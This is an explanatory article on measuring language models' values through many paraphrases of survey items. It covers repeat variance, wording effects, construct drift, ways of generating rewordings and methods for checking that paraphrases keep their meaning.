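# Measuring Language Model Values by Averaging over Many Paraphrases of Each Question

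## Why one wording is not enough to measure a model's values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. When people ask these models about religion, abortion, taxes or raising children, the answers often lean one way. To find out which way, researchers usually give the model a social science questionnaire written for people and treat its answers as a measurement of its values. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use words like "values" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses that a test can detect, and make no claim about a mental state behind them.

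A model may answer a question differently when the wording changes slightly. One proposed remedy is to write many versions of each question, sometimes dozens or hundreds, and average the results. Whether that helps depends on why the answers differed.

### How a value question reaches a model

Two questionnaires come up often. The World Values Survey, which academic teams have run in waves since 1981 in more than a hundred countries, covers religion, family, politics, work and morality. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, consists of short descriptions of people (40 in one common version), and respondents say how much each person is like them.

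The World Values Survey asks about family with the instruction "For each of the following, indicate how important it is in your life", according to the text reproduced by IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys. The respondent can answer "very important", "rather important", "not very important" or "not at all important". This is an item, meaning a question or statement meant to reveal a value. The value itself, here how important family is to the respondent, is the construct. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers to items.

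A model has no card to read and no interviewer to listen to, so the researcher has to put everything in the prompt, the text sent to the model. The template used in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) has up to four parts. For the family item, these would be an opening instruction ("Please answer the following question"), the item ("How important is family in your life?"), the four options, and a closing sentence telling the model it must pick exactly one.

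There are two common ways to read the reply. The simpler is to let the model write and match its text to an option. The other requires access to the model's internal scores. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that draws on work at Google in 2022, scored each option as a continuation of the question and rescaled the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}$$

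Here $L_k$ is the likelihood that the model assigns to option $k$ given the question, and $p_k$ is that option's share. On the family item Google's PaLM model leaned heavily towards "very important". So do people: the counts in IHSN's *Family important (V4)* imply that about 90 per cent of those asked in the survey's fifth wave chose that option. It would be tempting to stop there and report that the model and most of humanity agree about family. (Johnson also found that PaLM favoured the phrase "very important" in neutral contexts with no survey question at all, which ought to dampen the enthusiasm.)

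### Three reasons why two answers differ

In May 2022 Johnson put several versions of the family question to LaMDA, another Google model. Johnson asked twice how important family was in LaMDA's life. In one answer family was "super important", and in the other it was the most important thing. When Johnson asked "How important or not important is family in your life?", both answers ranked friends above family. The answer to "How unimportant is family in your life?" described being close to siblings and father, less close to mother, and not at all close to the extended family.

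Chance could account for some of this. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. A setting called temperature controls how much these picks vary; at zero, the software always takes the most likely word. The spread in answers to an unchanged prompt is called the repeat variance. Researchers can reduce its effect by repeating the prompt. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which put questions from the European Social Survey to several models, asked each question 20 times. But repetition improves only the estimate of the answer to the wording used, and doesn't show how the model would answer a different wording.

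The words of the question can also move the answer when the meaning stays put. Johnson's alternatives for the family item include "How much does family matter in your life?" and a request to rate how important family is. Each is a paraphrase, a rewording intended to ask the same thing, and the part of the spread that comes from switching between versions is the wording variance. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, separated it from chance by running four families of models at temperature zero, so that any change in the answer had to come from a change in the prompt. For each item they computed the share of prompt versions that gave the most common answer:

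$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

where $n_i(y)$ counts the versions of item $i$ that produced answer $y$, and $N_i$ is the number of valid versions. A score of 1 means that nothing moved. On questions about values and opinions, which included World Values Survey items, the average was 0.888 when only the phrasing of the instruction changed and 0.328 when the options changed places. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single prompted answer should not count as a stable measurement of a model's values.

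Small changes of this kind are easy to make without noticing. The 2017 web questionnaire of the European Values Study has nearly the same family item as the World Values Survey, but two of the four options differ. It uses "quite important" instead of "rather important", and "not important" instead of "not very important". Few human respondents would care whether they saw "quite" or "rather", but Johnson found that the models sometimes gave options containing "rather" almost no probability, whatever the question was about. The choice of survey could therefore plausibly alter a model's score.

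The remaining possibility is construct drift, in which rewording changes what an item measures, a problem that more runs will not correct. "How unimportant is family in your life?" suggests that the asker expects family to be somewhat unimportant, and a person might well respond by describing ways in which it is. Johnson treats the LaMDA prompts as near-equivalents and reads the divergent replies as sensitivity to surface wording. That seems right for "important or not important", which is hard to read as a different question, but less obviously right for "unimportant". Chance could also explain the divergence, since the table has at most two replies per wording, from a model without a fixed opinion to compare them with.

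A researcher might deliberately change an item's framing, which is the perspective, context or tone in which it is presented, as distinct from its wording. For example, the researcher might ask the model to answer as a parent, or place the item in a conversation about whether to accept a job abroad. All the paraphrases of one item form its paraphrase set, and a collection of items with their paraphrase sets is an item bank. The prompt ensemble is larger than the paraphrase set because it combines each paraphrase with everything else that varies. Ten paraphrases of the family item, three instructions, two orders for the options and two framings make $10 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 120$ prompts, all nominally about family.

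### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Survey researchers knew long before language models existed that rewording a question can accidentally turn it into a different one. The best-known case comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In the mid-1980s it gave randomly chosen groups different labels for the same area of spending. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that in 1984, 24.6 per cent of those asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 64.0 per cent of those asked about "assistance to the poor". In 1985 the figures were 19.3 and 64.7 per cent. *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski) reports a similar gap in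 1986, with figures of 23.1 and 62.8 per cent.

A gap that size could appear even if the two labels measure the same thing, because "welfare" might just be an uglier word that pushes everyone's answer down. Smith therefore checked which other attitudes were associated with each answer. Racial attitudes were about equally associated with both versions, which counts against the popular explanation that Americans heard "welfare" as a code word for race. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on "welfare" were more likely to say that their taxes were too high, while the association was reversed for "assistance to the poor". The tax association for "welfare" nearly vanished in 1985, but Smith treats that result as an outlier because the association was significant in four of six surveys. Answers to the "poor" versions were also more closely associated with general attitudes to redistribution.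 Smith concludes that both labels measure support for the welfare state, but that answers about "welfare" also reflect concern about waste and perhaps bureaucracy.

Rasinski argued against an older view that wording works by persuasion and mostly sways people with little education or unsettled opinions. Among college-educated respondents in 1984, support for more spending was 17.9 per cent when the question used the phrase "assistance to big cities" and 51.0 per cent when it used "solving the problems of big cities". Among those who had not finished high school, the difference was smaller, 30.0 against 49.3 per cent. The view that the two phrases bring different things to mind explains this better than persuasion does. Rasinski admits that the evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the respondents what they were thinking of, and the pattern was not the same for every topic.

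A label can also hide agreement with the value it names. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question named it, but endorsed it more strongly when a question described a concrete situation. *LKValues* attributes this to the term being unfamiliar. If so, a set of paraphrases that used only near-synonyms for "political freedom" could have repeatedly missed respondents' support for it.

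Smith advised using several measures, since each item showed only a small part of what the public thought. The modern argument for using many prompts is similar. But the simple average of the two 1985 figures is 42 per cent, which matches neither group's answer to the question it heard. That average may be defensible as an index of broad sympathy for public assistance, but as an estimate of support for "welfare" it is off by more than 20 points.

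### From one prompt to many

A 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues did much to draw attention to these worries about language models. They examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt.

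When the prompt didn't force a choice, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions in the study gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. In most of the invalid replies, the model stressed that it had no opinions. Röttger and colleagues then ended the prompt with increasingly forceful sentences, one of which warned that the user would otherwise lose their job. These mostly got GPT-3.5 to pick an option but hardly ever worked on GPT-4.

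They next took the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, set the temperature to zero, and tried ten near-identical versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". GPT-3.5 agreed under one version and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model's two most extreme overall positions were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same chart. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten versions, so any single version would have shown the rough direction.

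The propositions themselves never changed in that experiment. Röttger and colleagues use "paraphrase" to mean a rewording of the instruction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) also describes "11 semantically equivalent paraphrases per statement" but lists eleven ways of introducing an unchanged statement. The distinction matters because rewording a proposition can change what it is about, as "welfare" did, while swapping "opinion" for "view" in the instruction is unlikely to.

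Röttger and colleagues called for extensive robustness tests, settings closer to real use, and claims confined to the setting of the test, but they did not propose averaging. Using all ten prompts is an obvious next step when a result depends on an arbitrary choice among them, and others have taken it. Johnson had already averaged over 6 to 20 paraphrases per item. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) averaged five prompt versions of Schwartz's questionnaire and found that scores varied across them by 9.3 per cent of their mean, compared with 2.5 per cent for decisions in concrete scenarios. Relying on one version can also produce a spurious finding. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic score differed by 2.125 points between Spanish and English under the official wording of the Political Compass Test, but by only 0.031 points,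 in the other direction, under a paraphrased one. Other differences between languages remained under the paraphrase.

Averaging assumes that each version of a question gives the model's answer on the construct plus an effect specific to its wording, and that these effects partly cancel over many versions. How fast they cancel depends on the variances, and researchers can check, at least in part, whether the versions mean the same thing. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) raises a more basic doubt: if a model's answers shift under changes that should not matter, using more prompts does not settle whether any consistent "belief" lies behind them. An average over 120 prompts about family will always produce a number, but that number may mix answers to several different questions rather than estimate something stable about the model.

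## How the sets of rewordings, orderings and framings are built

An average over 120 prompts can measure different things depending on which prompts the researcher includes. A change to a prompt can be as slight as a capital letter, or it can tell the model to answer as a far-right voter, and papers often count both as "prompt variations". So the number of versions alone is not very informative. What varies between them matters more, as does whether the researcher meant the answer to stay the same.

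### From a capital letter to a new situation

The smallest changes are to spelling, punctuation and capital letters. Johnson sometimes got different distributions of answers from "organisation" and "organization", which mean the same thing, and from "God" with and without its capital, though lower-case "god" may change the meaning slightly because it could refer to any god. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared changes that should make no difference with changes that survey researchers know affect people's answers, such as asking whether to "forbid" something instead of whether to "allow" it. Every model's answers shifted significantly on changes that should make no difference.

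A paraphrase can change both the sentence structure and every word, as in the example "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" from Wahle (2025), *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. Other rewordings keep the meaning only in some contexts. "Club" and "nightclub" are paraphrases only if the speaker has dancing in mind, and value questions are full of such pairs. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which measures models' stances towards politicians' social media posts, asks five direct questions about each post, on alignment, favorability, compatibility, agreement and support, and treats them all as measures of one stance. They may well be equivalent for a post attacking an opponent. But a post welcoming a new bridge is compatible with nearly everyone's politics, including those of people who would not bother to support it.

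Changing a question's grammar seems less likely to alter its meaning than changing its vocabulary. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) defines four rewrites, meant to preserve meaning, for 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. One statement is "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." The first rewrite makes it passive, the second replaces "request" with "make a request for", and the other two move the emphasis with openings such as "It is the vaccination certificate that" and "What the organizers of events should be able to request is". All four keep who does what to whom, but the "It is" version also hints that organizers could ask for the certificate and not for something else, and a respondent could reasonably react to that.

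A researcher can also keep the item fixed and change the instruction around it, as Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues did when they swapped "opinion" for "view". Other changes to the instruction are harder to call neutral. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its templates as semantically equivalent, but they seem to give the model three different tasks: expressing a stance, inferring how a described person would respond, and taking on that person's role.

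Reversing the order of the answer options or changing any labels they have, such as A and B, should not affect a careful respondent's answer. *Political Ideology Shifts* tried four orders on 20,000 descriptions of people. Removing an option is riskier. In Johnson's illustration, dropping "not at all important" from the family item might lower the probability of "very important" from 84 to 75 per cent and raise that of "not very important" from 7 to 15, even though the dropped option had little probability. Because the options are part of the question, a set of paraphrases should normally use the same ones throughout.

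Polarity reversal deliberately changes a sentence's meaning, but the item should still measure the same construct once the researcher has flipped the score back. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire and took care to keep reverse-scored items reverse-scored.

An item can be reversed in more than one way, and different ways can give different results, so a paper that says only that it "reversed polarity" leaves out an important detail. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026; not the Huang cited above) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models. The main experiment reversed each question by changing one word, from "Do you APPROVE" of the action to "Do you OPPOSE" it. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, tended to say yes to both versions. This bias measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1, after balancing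 the order and labels of the options. Huang then replaced the whole question with one about the alternative course of action, so that "yes" supported the other side. The bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero.

Researchers usually change the point of view in a prompt to alter the answer, or at least to see whether it changes. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, told models to respond "from the perspective of a person who is" far left, far right, 81 years old, Danish and so on. An average over those answers would describe a small imaginary population rather than the model. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models 50 milder self-descriptions, with bland lines like "My favorite holiday is Halloween", because their statistical analysis required something like a sample of different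 respondents. Johnson also tried assigning personas, but left them out of the benchmark because they could amplify stereotypes.

The largest changes are to the situation a question describes. *PoliticsBench* (2026) rewrites its political scenarios but keeps the actors, stakes and decisions fixed to preserve the meaning. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead varies the context deliberately, placing each of 242 World Values Survey items in 625 backgrounds to see how the answer changes.

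### Producing the versions

Whatever the method, versions generated from a seed prompt inherit its faults. Respondents to the World Values Survey choose up to five items from a list of qualities that children might learn at home. Johnson's sample prompt for one of these is "Do you think it's important for children to learn obedience at home?" A respondent could say yes to this question for every quality on the list, and even accurate paraphrases of it would omit the limit of five. Johnson restored the limit by scoring all the qualities and treating the five with the highest likelihood as the chosen ones.

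The quickest method is to have a language model do the rewriting. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to reword seven value statements from a Swiss voting questionnaire. For each statement, they called the model five times, asking for 20 rewordings each time, then deleted the duplicates and sampled 50 from the rest.

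Rewordings typically go wrong through a small change in meaning that passes for good style. One of the seven statements was "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures." One rewording was "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures", and another had "to be anxious about" in place of "to fear". Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to the first rewording and "yes" to the second. Haller and colleagues describe the two as having roughly the same meaning and treat the switch as instability, which it may be. But having nothing to fear from the measures can mean being in no danger from them, whereas being anxious is a feeling. Someone could think that the innocent are at some risk and still see no point in their worrying. A rewriting model may also soften blunt items. It could easily turn the Political Compass proposition that good parents sometimes have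 to "spank" their children into one about "physical discipline", which is broader and more respectable to agree with.

Tighter instructions and human checks improve the rewrites, but leave some statements without a valid version of every type. Huang and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-8B, examples of the exact rewrite they wanted and then checked every output by hand. They got valid versions with "It is" for 236 of the 239 statements, but valid passives for only 194 and constructions like "make a request for" for only 122. The raw averages for two types of rewrite therefore come from partly different sets of statements. Comparing only the statements that have both types avoids this problem.

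Round-trip translation rewords an item by machine-translating it into another language and back. Each intermediate language can give a new version, but short survey items often come back unchanged. "How important is family in your life?" probably will, because it translates into German almost word for word. When the wording does change, it tends to be where the two languages lack exact equivalents, which is also where the meaning is most likely to shift. "Rather important", for instance, could return as "quite important" or "fairly important", and Johnson's models were sensitive to the word "rather". Johnson kept the whole benchmark in English because machine translation might shift the meaning of delicate items. Gurgurov and colleagues used DeepL and Google Translate only for the instructions, since the Political Compass website already offered its propositions in all 14 of their languages.

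The third method is to write templates by hand, as fixed texts with gaps. Huang's templates have a gap for the dilemma and others for the courses of action, so the same template can be used for many dilemmas, and two versions differ only where the author wants them to. In the approve/oppose pairs, for example, only the verb differs. This makes templates the best method for isolating a cause. Their weakness is that the item usually goes in the gap, so its wording, which is most likely to matter, stays the same across templates. Varying the template around "Does the country spend too much on welfare?" doesn't show how answers change when "welfare" becomes "assistance to the poor". Templates also reflect their author's phrasing habits, and people who write ten instructions in an afternoon tend to make them similar.

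### One statement, 120 prompts

The remaining method, full crossing, uses every combination of the pieces that the other methods supply. The World Values Survey statement "men make better political leaders than women do", which Johnson also used, can serve as an example. Its answer options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option.

The researcher starts with ten wordings of the same claim. These could include "Men are better political leaders than women", "Compared with women, men make better political leaders" and "Men are better than women at leading in politics". "Male politicians do a better job than female ones" makes a different claim, because it is about the politicians who currently exist. A respondent could agree with the first three but reject this one, thinking that the few women who reach the top are exceptionally good.

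Each wording then needs a reversed partner, which anyone who rejects the original should accept. For "Men make better political leaders than women do", the correct partner is the plain negation, "Men do not make better political leaders than women do", although it is clumsy. Swapping the sexes to get "Women make better political leaders than men do" produces misleading scores. Suppose that "strongly disagree" scores 1 and "strongly agree" scores 4, and that the researcher flips reversed items by subtracting the score from 5. Someone who firmly believes that sex makes no difference will strongly disagree with both the original and the swapped version, scoring 1 on the first and $5 - 1 = 4$ on the second. The average is 2.5, the exact middle of the scale, so a committed egalitarian is recorded as a moderate.

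Adding three instructions and two option orders gives

$$10 \text{ wordings} \times 2 \text{ polarities} \times 3 \text{ instructions} \times 2 \text{ orders} = 120 \text{ prompts}.$$

One of the prompts would read: "State your opinion on the following proposition: Compared with women, men do not make better political leaders. Strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree." The researcher writes only 25 pieces of text (20 sentences, three instructions and two lists of options), and a short program combines them into 120 prompts. Such a large count can mislead, because the prompts contain only ten wordings of the statement, or twenty with the reversals.

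Crossing the wordings, orderings and framings makes it possible to separate their effects. The 120 prompts include 60 pairs that differ only in the order of the options, so the average difference within those pairs estimates the effect of order with everything else balanced. To check its robustness, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its experiments with a new wording and a reversed answer scale at the same time. After the answers were recoded to match, the two versions differed by an average of 1.052 points on a five-point scale for tweets and 0.809 for news. This is informative as a stress test, but it can't show whether the wording or the scale caused the difference.

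Huang gives the algebra for a simple case. When a model gets an approve question and an oppose question, both answered yes or no, its answers may contradict each other because it favours one of the words or because it favours one of the places on the page. Let $d_{\text{yf}}$ be the size of the contradiction when "yes" comes first and $d_{\text{nf}}$ its size when "no" comes first. The pull of the word keeps its sign when the order changes, and the pull of the position reverses, so

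$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}}).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, $d_{\text{yf}}$ was $-0.91$, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$ where negative values mean a pull towards "no". The word contributed $-0.70$ and the position $-0.21$, a pull towards whichever answer came last. These two terms imply that $d_{\text{nf}}$ was $-0.49$, so a study that always printed "no" first would have found a bias about half as large in the same model.

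The drawback is the number of model calls. Applying the 120-prompt design to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test produces 7,440 prompts, and repeating each 20 times takes 148,800 calls per model. Huang's experiment took 1.35 million calls in total.

### What the existing banks vary

*LLM Tropes* was one of the first large designs of this kind for political values. Wright and colleagues combined 21 descriptions of a person, covering age, gender, nationality, class and political orientation, with 20 instructions from the earlier study by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues. Half of the instructions tell the model to choose an option. The other half set a scene, such as "A news reporter stops you on the street and asks your opinion", and let the model write freely. This makes $21 \times 20 = 420$ prompts for each of the 62 Political Compass propositions, or 26,040 answers from each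 of six models.

Giving the persona an explicit political orientation shifted the result significantly in almost every case, and Mixtral could end up at the far left or the far right of the chart depending on the description. Age and nationality had no significant effect. The form of the instruction also changed the answers. Llama 3 mostly agreed with the propositions when it had to pick an option, and disagreed more, or stayed neutral, when it could write freely. Wright and colleagues also grouped similar sentences from the written explanations, and found the same arguments recurring across models and prompts even where the stances differed. The arguments a model gives for a position may therefore be more repeatable than the position itself. The 420 prompts can't show the effect of rewording a proposition, because the propositions never change.

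The same is true of several other large designs.

| Source | Prompts per item | What varies | Does the item's wording change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 6 to 20 | Wording of the question | Yes |
| Haller and colleagues | 50 | Wording of the statement | Yes |
| Wright and colleagues | 420 | 21 personas, 20 instructions | No |
| Huang | About 439 | Question, polarity, option order, labels, answer format | The closing question does, the dilemma does not |
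| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 | 50 self-descriptions, 25 combinations of instruction and answer scale | No |

Designs that reword the item use the fewest versions. Johnson's thesis reports 6 to 20 paraphrases per item in its main text, but about 6 to 10 in one table and 6 to 12 in the summary at the end of the chapter, so the upper figure of 20 may be too high. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions and averaged the answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reworded all 62 Political Compass propositions in English, Spanish and French, but only once in each language. Across the propositions, answers to the new and official wordings correlated at between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the model and language.

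A practical reason for this pattern is that one instruction works for every item, while each rewording works for only one item and someone has to check it.

### Fifty rewrites by one writer

Using a language model removes most of the labour of writing rewordings, but the results tend to be similar in style. Fifty rewordings from GPT-3.5 all start from the same seed and reflect the same tendencies in word choice, formality and what counts as reasonable phrasing. If the model uses "individuals" more often than "people", many of the fifty will contain "individuals". If it tends to soften harsh statements, most will be softer than the original. Deleting duplicates removes identical sentences but doesn't correct these tendencies.

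Suppose that each rewording $j$ shifts the answer by an amount $g + e_j$, where $g$ comes from the generator's habits and $e_j$ is peculiar to that rewording and zero on average. The average shift over $n$ rewordings is then

$$\bar{w} = g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j.$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first does not, however many rewordings the same generator supplies. Fifty rewordings from one generator are therefore worth less than fifty independent ones.

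It is hard to know how large $g$ is in practice, because Haller and colleagues, Huang, Padó and Weeber, and *PoliticsBench* each used a single generator, and data from one generator can't separate its habits from the effects of rewording in general. The generator may also be related to the models under test. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write their rewrites, then tested two other Qwen3 models and two from Google's Gemma family. A model may well answer more consistently when the prompt is in its own family's style, which would have given the Qwen models a small advantage.

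Using several generators replaces one $g$ with an average of several, which should be smaller if their habits differ. It will not be zero, because companies train their models on much of the same text and tune them to be polite in similar ways. Human writers would add expressions that no model is likely to suggest, but if the research team does the writing, the set will reflect the team's habits instead, and probably its politics. The better reason to recruit varied writers is that people who hold the view in an item and people who reject it naturally put the question in different ways.

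The remaining source is real user messages. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, started from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of conversations with chatbots. Keyword and language filters, followed by a GPT-4 classifier, cut these to 32,100 messages about political issues, and a second classifier found 8,700 that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students then replaced the issue in each message with a gap and removed any phrase that took a side. They kept everything else, including misspellings such as "write me a poeem about". This left 3,916 distinct templates. Combining them with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gives 2,490,576 prompts, though the experiments used a sample of 1,000 templates.

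The *IssueBench* templates are a sample of how people have asked chatbots for help with writing about politics, at least in English and in those five collections, so an average over them estimates what such users would tend to get. An average over generated rewordings covers only the phrasings the generator happens to produce, which isn't of interest in itself. The *IssueBench* estimate isn't weighted by use, however, because Röttger and colleagues merged identical templates among the 5,362 that the students produced. A request that many people typed therefore counts no more than the single request for "a very bad and chaotic rap". Restoring the original frequencies would be easy, and would be better for a claim about typical users.

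This method mostly doesn't work for survey items. People often ask chatbots for essays about immigration, but they seldom ask one how important family is in its life, so there may be no natural stock of phrasings of that question to draw on.

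## Checking that the versions ask the same thing

A paraphrase may not ask the same thing as the original, even if its writer meant it to. To check, researchers can read the versions themselves, pay other people to rate them, ask another model, compute a similarity score, test whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, exclude certain changes of wording by rule, or put every version to human respondents. The choice of method can greatly affect how many paraphrases are rejected. For one dataset of value questions, the authors read the paraphrases themselves and rejected fewer than 1 in 100, while a later screen of part of the same data rejected more than 1 in 6.

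Some of that gap comes from two different meanings of "the same thing." In conversation, two questions are the same if a listener would take one as a repeat of the other. Measurement needs a stricter test, by which two questions are different if someone who understands both and holds steady views could still answer them differently. "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" are the same by either test. "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" is a different question by either test, since people can disapprove of something without wanting to ban it. The difficult pairs sound like repeats, but a careful person could answer them differently.

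### How GPT-4 wrote ValueConsistency

The euthanasia questions come from ValueConsistency, a dataset introduced in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). GPT-4 did almost all the writing. It proposed controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, in each country's main language. It then wrote yes-or-no questions on each topic, labelled the stance each answer expressed, reworded the questions and translated many of them. Its instructions for rewording were to ask the same thing, avoid biasing the result in any direction, and make sure that anyone who would answer "yes" to the original would also answer "yes" to the new version.

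The dataset's total of 8,005 questions counts every version and translation separately. Without the translations there are 3,793, or roughly 760 different questions in five versions each, including the original. The translated sets have six versions.

Two authors first checked whether each question belonged to its topic, using English translations of the non-English ones. They deleted 7 of the 139 controversial English questions. One of these, under women's rights, asked whether women's rights "are adequately protected in your country". A committed feminist could answer either way depending on the country, so the answer is a poor measure of support for women's rights. Checking the paraphrases would not have exposed this fault, because five accurate paraphrases would all share it.

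### Readers and raters

The authors then read all the English paraphrases. Among 657 controversial cases they found three rewordings that changed the meaning, "and there only subtly", and removed them. They found none among 396 uncontroversial cases. These totals are close to five times the number of questions left after the deletions, so they seem to include the original questions, whose meaning can't have changed. Without the originals, there are about 525 controversial rewordings, and three failures is still only about 0.6 per cent.

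Authors know what each question is for, which helps them notice when a rewording misses the point. That knowledge can also make them miss small changes in meaning, because someone who has just read the original can easily read its meaning into a rewording that says something slightly different.

For the German, Chinese and Japanese sets, Moore and colleagues recruited people fluent in both English and the language of the set. Each rater saw all the versions of one question and answered "yes" or "no" to "Are all these questions asking the same thing?" The paper's text gives the number of judgments as 546, but its table gives 562, which matches the sum of the table's counts by language. Of those 562 judgments, 389 (69 per cent) were "yes". The rate ranged from 64 per cent for controversial questions in Japanese to 75 per cent for uncontroversial ones in German. The English sets had no outside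 raters.

At first sight 69 per cent looks far worse than the authors' result, but the raters judged whole sets, and one bad rewording is enough to fail a set. If each of four rewordings independently keeps the meaning with probability $q$, the whole set passes with probability $q^4$, and

$$q^4 = 0.69 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.91.$$

On that assumption, about 9 per cent of rewordings failed. Even if every failed set had only one bad rewording, the figure would be about 8 per cent, and it would be higher if the bad ones were concentrated in the same sets. GPT-4 may have written worse paraphrases in Japanese than in English. Some raters were probably careless too, but if every set were sound, about 62 per cent of the judgments would have to be coin flips to produce this result.

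Moore and colleagues report that the raters approved the sets significantly more than 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. This is a weak test, because a dataset in which two in five sets were faulty could pass it with enough raters. A better test would include some sets with a deliberate change of meaning, to show how often raters notice one. The same study made a similar comparison for controversy. Raters called 77 per cent of the supposedly controversial topics controversial, compared with 46 per cent of the others.

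Raters may also disagree with each other, and a high raw agreement rate can hide this. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the task instructions in two benchmarks, LMENTRY (simple language puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter) and BIG-bench Hard (more difficult reasoning). A team member read every rewording and judged 2,186 of 2,429 (90 per cent) correct for LMENTRY and 2,209 of 2,615 (84 per cent) correct for BIG-bench Hard. On LMENTRY, 96 per cent passed with one method of prompting GPT-3.5 and 79 per cent with another.

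A second person rated 375 of the instructions. On the BIG-bench Hard ones the two raters agreed 91.6 per cent of the time, which sounds reassuring. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck, was only 0.491. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out the same number of approvals at random. Putting in 0.916 and 0.491 gives an $A_e$ of about 0.83. In other words, the raters agreed so often mainly because both approved nearly everything. They agreed much less about which instructions were faulty, and finding those is the purpose of the exercise.

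The study mainly found that valid rewordings changed the ranking of models. On one BIG-bench Hard task, a model called T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another. This result made the study an early and influential argument for testing with many prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues also concluded that the rewordings didn't need manual checking. That may be reasonable for task instructions, because rewording them doesn't change the right answer. But value items have no right answer, so a faulty rewording can replace one opinion with another without anyone noticing.

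More recent work on opinions has gone back to checking by hand. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions from several domains, each with five human-validated paraphrases. Models answer with "yes", "no" or "neither". This is a sixth as many paraphrases as thirty per question would give, and few enough for people to read in full. But "human-validated" can mean anything from a quick look by a colleague to a vote by five strangers, and the results above suggest that these checks would let through quite different versions.

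### A path to citizenship

Moore and colleagues give one example of a change in meaning they caught. One version reads "Should the government provide a path to citizenship" for immigrants without papers who are "currently living" in the country, while the other reads "Is it the government's responsibility to offer a route to citizenship" for those residing there.

A person might think that legalizing these immigrants would be good for the economy but that the country owes them nothing. That person would say "yes" to the version with "should" and "no" to the version with "responsibility". Committed supporters and firm opponents would each give the same answer to both versions, so the difference shows up only among people in the middle. The word "currently" might also matter, since it could suggest a one-time amnesty for people already there.

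Automatic scores have trouble with this pair. The simplest score counts shared words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied rewordings of factual and mathematical questions, divided that count by the length of the shorter text. The version with "should" has 16 words, and 11 of them also occur in the other version if "government's" counts as "government", so the overlap is $11/16 \approx 0.69$. A third version, "Should the state give people living here without papers a way to become citizens?", keeps "should" and asks much the same question as the original, but only 5 of its 14 words match, an overlap of 0.36. This measure therefore rates the faithful rewording as the less similar of the two.

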